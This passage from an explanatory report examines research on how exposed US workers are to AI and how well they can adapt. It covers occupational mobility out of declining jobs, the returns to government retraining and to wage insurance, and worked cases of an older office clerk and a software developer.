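Workers who are more exposed to AI tend to have more capacity to adapt, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million of them, or 4.2 per cent of all workers in the sample, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

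| Occupation | AI exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks (general) | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Software testers | 60 | 97 | 200,000 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 | 79,000 |
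| Marketing managers | 60 | 100 | 385,000 |

Exposure to AI correlates more strongly with savings (0.59) and population density (0.43) than with skill transferability (0.23). People in exposed jobs tend to be well placed to move mainly because they have money and live in cities, and their skills explain little of their advantage. Accountants and computer programmers rank only moderately despite their savings. Manning and Aguirre attribute this to relatively specialised skills or an older workforce.

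Readers may also see a figure of 3.3 million badly placed workers, or 2.5 per cent, which comes from the abstract on the web page of Manning and Aguirre's book chapter. That abstract covers 300 occupations. The current figure is 6.1 million, from the full text dated 9 January 2026, which covers 356 occupations.

The total is sensitive to small changes in the scores. Three of its ten occupations score just below the cut-off of 25: office clerks at 22, medical secretaries at 23 and insurance sales agents at 24. Together these three employ 3.8 million people, and if each had scored a few points higher, the total would have been 2.3 million. The finding that the work is mostly clerical is more reliable. Manning and Aguirre found the same concentration when they built the index in other ways.

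These workers may not lose their jobs. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current AI use. The index also relies on evidence from past layoffs, and Manning and Aguirre warn that if AI made whole skills redundant across many occupations, skills that transfer well today could stop doing so.

### Where people go when they leave declining jobs

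Records of job changes show where people went, whereas the index predicts who would find it hard to move. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) uses 2018 to 2024 data from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, to study workers in occupations where language models and related software could speed up more than half of the tasks. It classes occupations as growing, stable or declining according to the government's ten-year employment projections.

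Workers in declining occupations were no less likely to leave than workers in other occupations. About 10.1 per cent of them changed occupation within a year, the same as in stable occupations, compared with 9.5 per cent in growing ones. Some researchers nevertheless argue that workers in declining occupations are caught in a "mobility trap".

The evidence that workers are trapped therefore depends on where they went. The table is calculated from the shares of all moves that Song and colleagues report.

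| Left a... | Entered a declining occupation | Entered a stable occupation | Entered a growing occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining occupation | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Stable occupation | 23% | 47% | 29% |
| Growing occupation | 18% | 33% | 50% |

People who left declining occupations were much more likely than others to enter another declining one, so they may have to move again. But they entered growing occupations about as often as people who left stable ones did.

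The paper's best-known number makes the trap look much stronger. Its abstract describes people leaving a declining occupation as 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining occupation than a growing one, but the shares in the table differ by a factor of only 1.4. The 5.2 comes from dividing two odds ratios from a statistical model: 2.44 for entering another declining occupation instead of a stable one, and 0.47 for entering a growing occupation instead of a stable one.

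The model adjusts for the size of each occupation because growing occupations have more jobs on average, about 410,000 against 275,000, so movers would enter them more often even if they chose jobs at random. The model also adjusts for workers' characteristics. Its odds ratios apply to 2024. This is a reasonable way to study choices, but it doesn't give the proportion of people who end up in each kind of job.

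The same division gives nearly 3.5 for people who left stable occupations and 1.9 for people who left growing ones, so declining occupations attracted more movers for their size whatever job people came from. Only the gap between 5.2 and 3.5, a factor of about 1.5, is particular to people from declining occupations.

### Whether the moves paid

Song and colleagues count a move as upward if the new occupation's median pay is at least 5 per cent higher than the old one's. By this definition, nearly 70 per cent of moves from one declining occupation to another were not upward. The paper's introduction appears to apply that figure to everyone leaving a declining occupation and describes the moves as leading to lower status, but the figure also includes moves to occupations with similar pay.

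People who left declining occupations were the most likely to move up. For a white worker aged 35 to 56 with a high school education, the modelled chance of moving up is about 41 per cent after leaving a declining occupation, 34 per cent after a stable one and 31 per cent after a growing one. Those estimates assume the same type of destination for everyone. Weighting them by where people went gives about 37, 32 and 30 per cent.

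One likely reason is that declining occupations pay less, on average about $50,000 a year compared with $66,000 in stable occupations and $71,000 in growing ones. A worker in a low-paid occupation has more occupations that pay better than her own. The measure also uses the occupation's median pay, so it misses the pay cut an experienced clerk may take when she becomes a beginner in a better-paid occupation.

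Song and colleagues did not measure skill distance, so we can learn little about specific skills from this evidence. A move between two declining clerical occupations counts as part of the trap, even if the worker keeps nearly all her skills. The survey also does not distinguish people who were forced out from those who left for a better offer.

The study also does not isolate the effect of AI, because most of its data predate the spread of generative AI and it did not compare exposed occupations with less exposed ones. *Trapped in Declining Occupations* (2026), an earlier paper by Song, Brand and colleagues, describes a similar pattern from 2000 to 2020, so whatever keeps people in declining occupations was there before generative AI became widespread. Nearly 60 per cent of people who left declining occupations moved down, and moves from declining to growing occupations made up only 5 per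 cent of all moves.

A better test would follow people who had lost their jobs because of AI. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in unemployment benefit claims. The wider project, described in California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work*, will compare claimants from highly exposed occupations with similar claimants from less exposed ones, and measure whether they find jobs with comparable pay.

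Claims data cover real job losses soon after they happen. But an exposed occupation is an imperfect sign that AI caused a layoff. A software firm, for example, may lay people off because interest rates have risen. Claims data also miss people whom firms never hired.

### Retraining

Workers whose skills lose value can learn new ones, and the US government pays for job training for low-income and laid-off workers under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. The revised version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.9 million periods of this training between 2012 and 2024.

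They compared trainees with matched workers who had sought help from the same public services but received only job search assistance. People usually enter training after their earnings have fallen, and their pay might have recovered without it. Suppose a clerk normally earns $10,000 a quarter, drops to $6,000, and then recovers to $9,000 after a course, a gain of $3,000. If a similar clerk who had only job search assistance recovers to $8,000, the estimated return to the training is $1,000 a quarter.

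Workers from occupations with low AI exposure gained a lot from training throughout the period. For workers from highly exposed occupations, the return rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. Hyman and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and less to programmes that taught skills for working with AI.

The August 2025 version covered 1.6 million periods of training up to 2023, and reported an average return of about $1,470 a quarter for workers from highly exposed occupations, roughly 25 per cent less than for workers from less exposed ones. Those who trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040, 29 per cent less than exposed workers who trained for something else. Between 25 and 40 per cent of occupations counted as "AI retrainable", meaning that people who left them for more AI-intensive work were paid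 more. In both versions, exposed workers gained most by moving away from exposed work.

These results do not show that general training beats specific training, although the August version uses those words. It calls training for highly exposed work "specific" and other training "general". Those labels depend on how much of the new job AI could do, not on how many jobs use the skill. Nursing degrees are among the popular courses, and nursing skills are highly occupation-specific. If AI can do little of a nurse's work, a clerk who becomes a nurse has moved to less exposed work by learning a specific skill.

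The rise in returns has at least two other possible causes. Employers were short of staff after the pandemic, and Hyman and colleagues suggest that a training certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally turn down. If so, returns could fall again in a weaker labour market. The return is also measured against untrained workers, so it would rise if those who went back to exposed jobs had started to do worse, even if the courses had not improved.

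The August version included only people who had earnings in all three quarters before training and all three after it, so it cannot show whether training helped people find work. Three quarters is also a short time to judge a new career. Only 22 per cent of training records had complete occupation codes, though people with missing codes looked similar to the others.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analysed more than 23 million participation records from the same programme, covering 2017 to 2023. It found that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and that many returned to their old field. Most successes came from higher pay in the same type of work, and some of that increase may have been recovery that would have happened without the programme, which a comparison group is meant to remove.

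The 2026 paper scored jobs by how routine they are, while Hyman and colleagues used AI exposure. A job such as programming can be highly exposed without being very routine. The larger set of records presumably also includes people who received only job search help. Both papers could be right if a minority of participants moved to less exposed work and gained a lot. Hyman and colleagues have the better evidence on pay because of their comparison group, but their average return does not mean that most clerks who enrol will leave clerical work.

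### Wage insurance

Retraining takes time, and a 58-year-old may not have enough working years left to recoup the cost. Wage insurance instead reduces the loss from taking a lower-paid job. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes a version for Americans who lose their jobs because of international trade. Workers aged 50 or over who take a lower-paid job can receive up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Unlike the ordinary programme for trade-displaced workers, it doesn't require them to attend training.

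The payment is larger for people who lose more, so it should help workers with specific skills most. In the earlier example, a forced move cuts the specific worker's pay from 110 to 80 and the general worker's from 100 to 95. While it lasted, wage insurance at the full rate would raise the specific worker's income to 95 and the general worker's to 97.5.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups are much alike, but only the older one can claim wage insurance. Eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the first two years, and their total earnings were higher in the long run, largely because they spent less time out of work. The programme also saved the government money overall, since people collected fewer benefits and paid more tax.

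The main worry about wage insurance is that it encourages people to take the first job they find. The NBER, the US research organisation that published the study as a working paper, noted that this could lead to worse job matches and low wages that persist after the payments end. The long-run earnings are evidence that this did not happen on average. It could still happen to workers with specific skills, because some displaced specialists find better jobs by searching for longer, and a subsidy for accepting lower pay encourages them to stop sooner.

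*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), a smaller study of Virginia, found that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance has an advantage for older workers because it pays out immediately.

All this evidence concerns workers around age 50 who lost their jobs to trade. A trade shock usually leaves plenty of jobs in other industries. If AI reduced demand for office work everywhere, a displaced clerk might not find a new job, and wage insurance pays only people who are working again.

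### A long-serving office clerk

Clerks have an exposure of 50 per cent and an adaptive capacity of 22, but these are averages for 2.5 million people. Age lowers the adaptive capacity of a 57-year-old clerk who has worked for the same firm for 25 years, but savings built up over that time may raise it well above that of most clerks.

An American clerk's skills are probably not very specific to her occupation. Commercial employees, who do similar work, had the most general skill bundle of all the Swiss apprenticeships. If she left her job, she would mostly lose things tied to her firm, such as her knowledge of its systems and customers and the pay that comes with long service. She might keep some of that pay by staying in the same industry.

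An office clerk's general skills qualify her for many other jobs, but often ones that AI threatens at least as much. Secretaries and receptionists, for example, are more exposed than office clerks. Reception work requires similar skills, but a clerk who moved into it might have to move again.

Retraining for a quite different job could pay, depending on which estimate applies to her. In the August 2025 version, trainees had earned about $40,000 a year before training, in 2010 dollars. If a course kept her out of work for a year at that salary, a gain of $2,900 a quarter would repay the lost earnings in about three and a half years. At the pre-2020 return of $900 a quarter, it would take eleven years, and she would have retired by then. Tuition is free under the federal programme, and any benefits she received while training would shorten both periods. But both returns are averages over trainees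 of all ages, and older people find it harder to get hired, so she would probably gain somewhat less. Wage insurance would suit her better if she could get it, but the US scheme covers only job losses caused by trade.

An office clerk of 57 may not have to move, since employers have so far cut jobs in exposed occupations largely by hiring fewer young people. Harvard Gazette (2025) lists office clerks, cashiers and customer service representatives among the most common exposed occupations in the retraining data, so many clerks do lose their jobs. But if she keeps hers until 65, her firm-specific skills will have remained useful, and a course at 57 would have cost her a year's pay with no benefit.

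### A software developer

A 38-year-old developer in a large city, with 15 years' experience and substantial savings, could afford to search for several months, and many employers use the languages she knows. Jobs close to hers, such as web developer and software tester, score 97 for adaptive capacity. If her firm closed while others kept hiring, she would probably recover quickly, as college graduates in large markets did in Moretti and Yi's data.

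A fall in demand for coding everywhere would be much harder on her. Web developers have an exposure of 64 per cent, software testers 60 per cent and computer network architects 56 per cent, so her nearest alternatives could lose value at the same time as her own job. Her skill transferability would then overstate her options, as the bookkeeper's did. She would still have her savings, the part of the index least affected by this kind of shock.

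The retraining studies are of little use to her because most of the trainees had modest pay. They gained by leaving exposed work, but many had little specialised pay to lose. Her pay is already near the top among exposed occupations, so most moves into work that AI cannot do, such as the skilled trades, would start with a large pay cut. Research on whether education protects people after a layoff is mixed. One study that Manning and Aguirre cite found wage losses of 20 per cent for people with a bachelor's degree and 3 per cent for those who had not finished high school, while another found smaller losses among the better educated.

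Moving to a related job is more promising than moving to a distant one. A programmer who has spent years writing software for hospitals also knows something about how hospitals work, and she could look for jobs there that need both kinds of knowledge. The IG experiment gives some support for this, since AI helped people with neighbouring work much more than with distant work. The move would not help her if the new job consisted mainly of tasks that AI could do without her.

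The occupation's score fits a new graduate much less well. She has the same exposure as the experienced developer, but she has few savings and no finished projects to show an employer, and firms have cut hiring of beginners most. She has more time to earn back the cost of learning something else, and she has invested less in coding. But if she has never had a job, she usually cannot claim unemployment benefits while she looks for one, as a displaced developer can.
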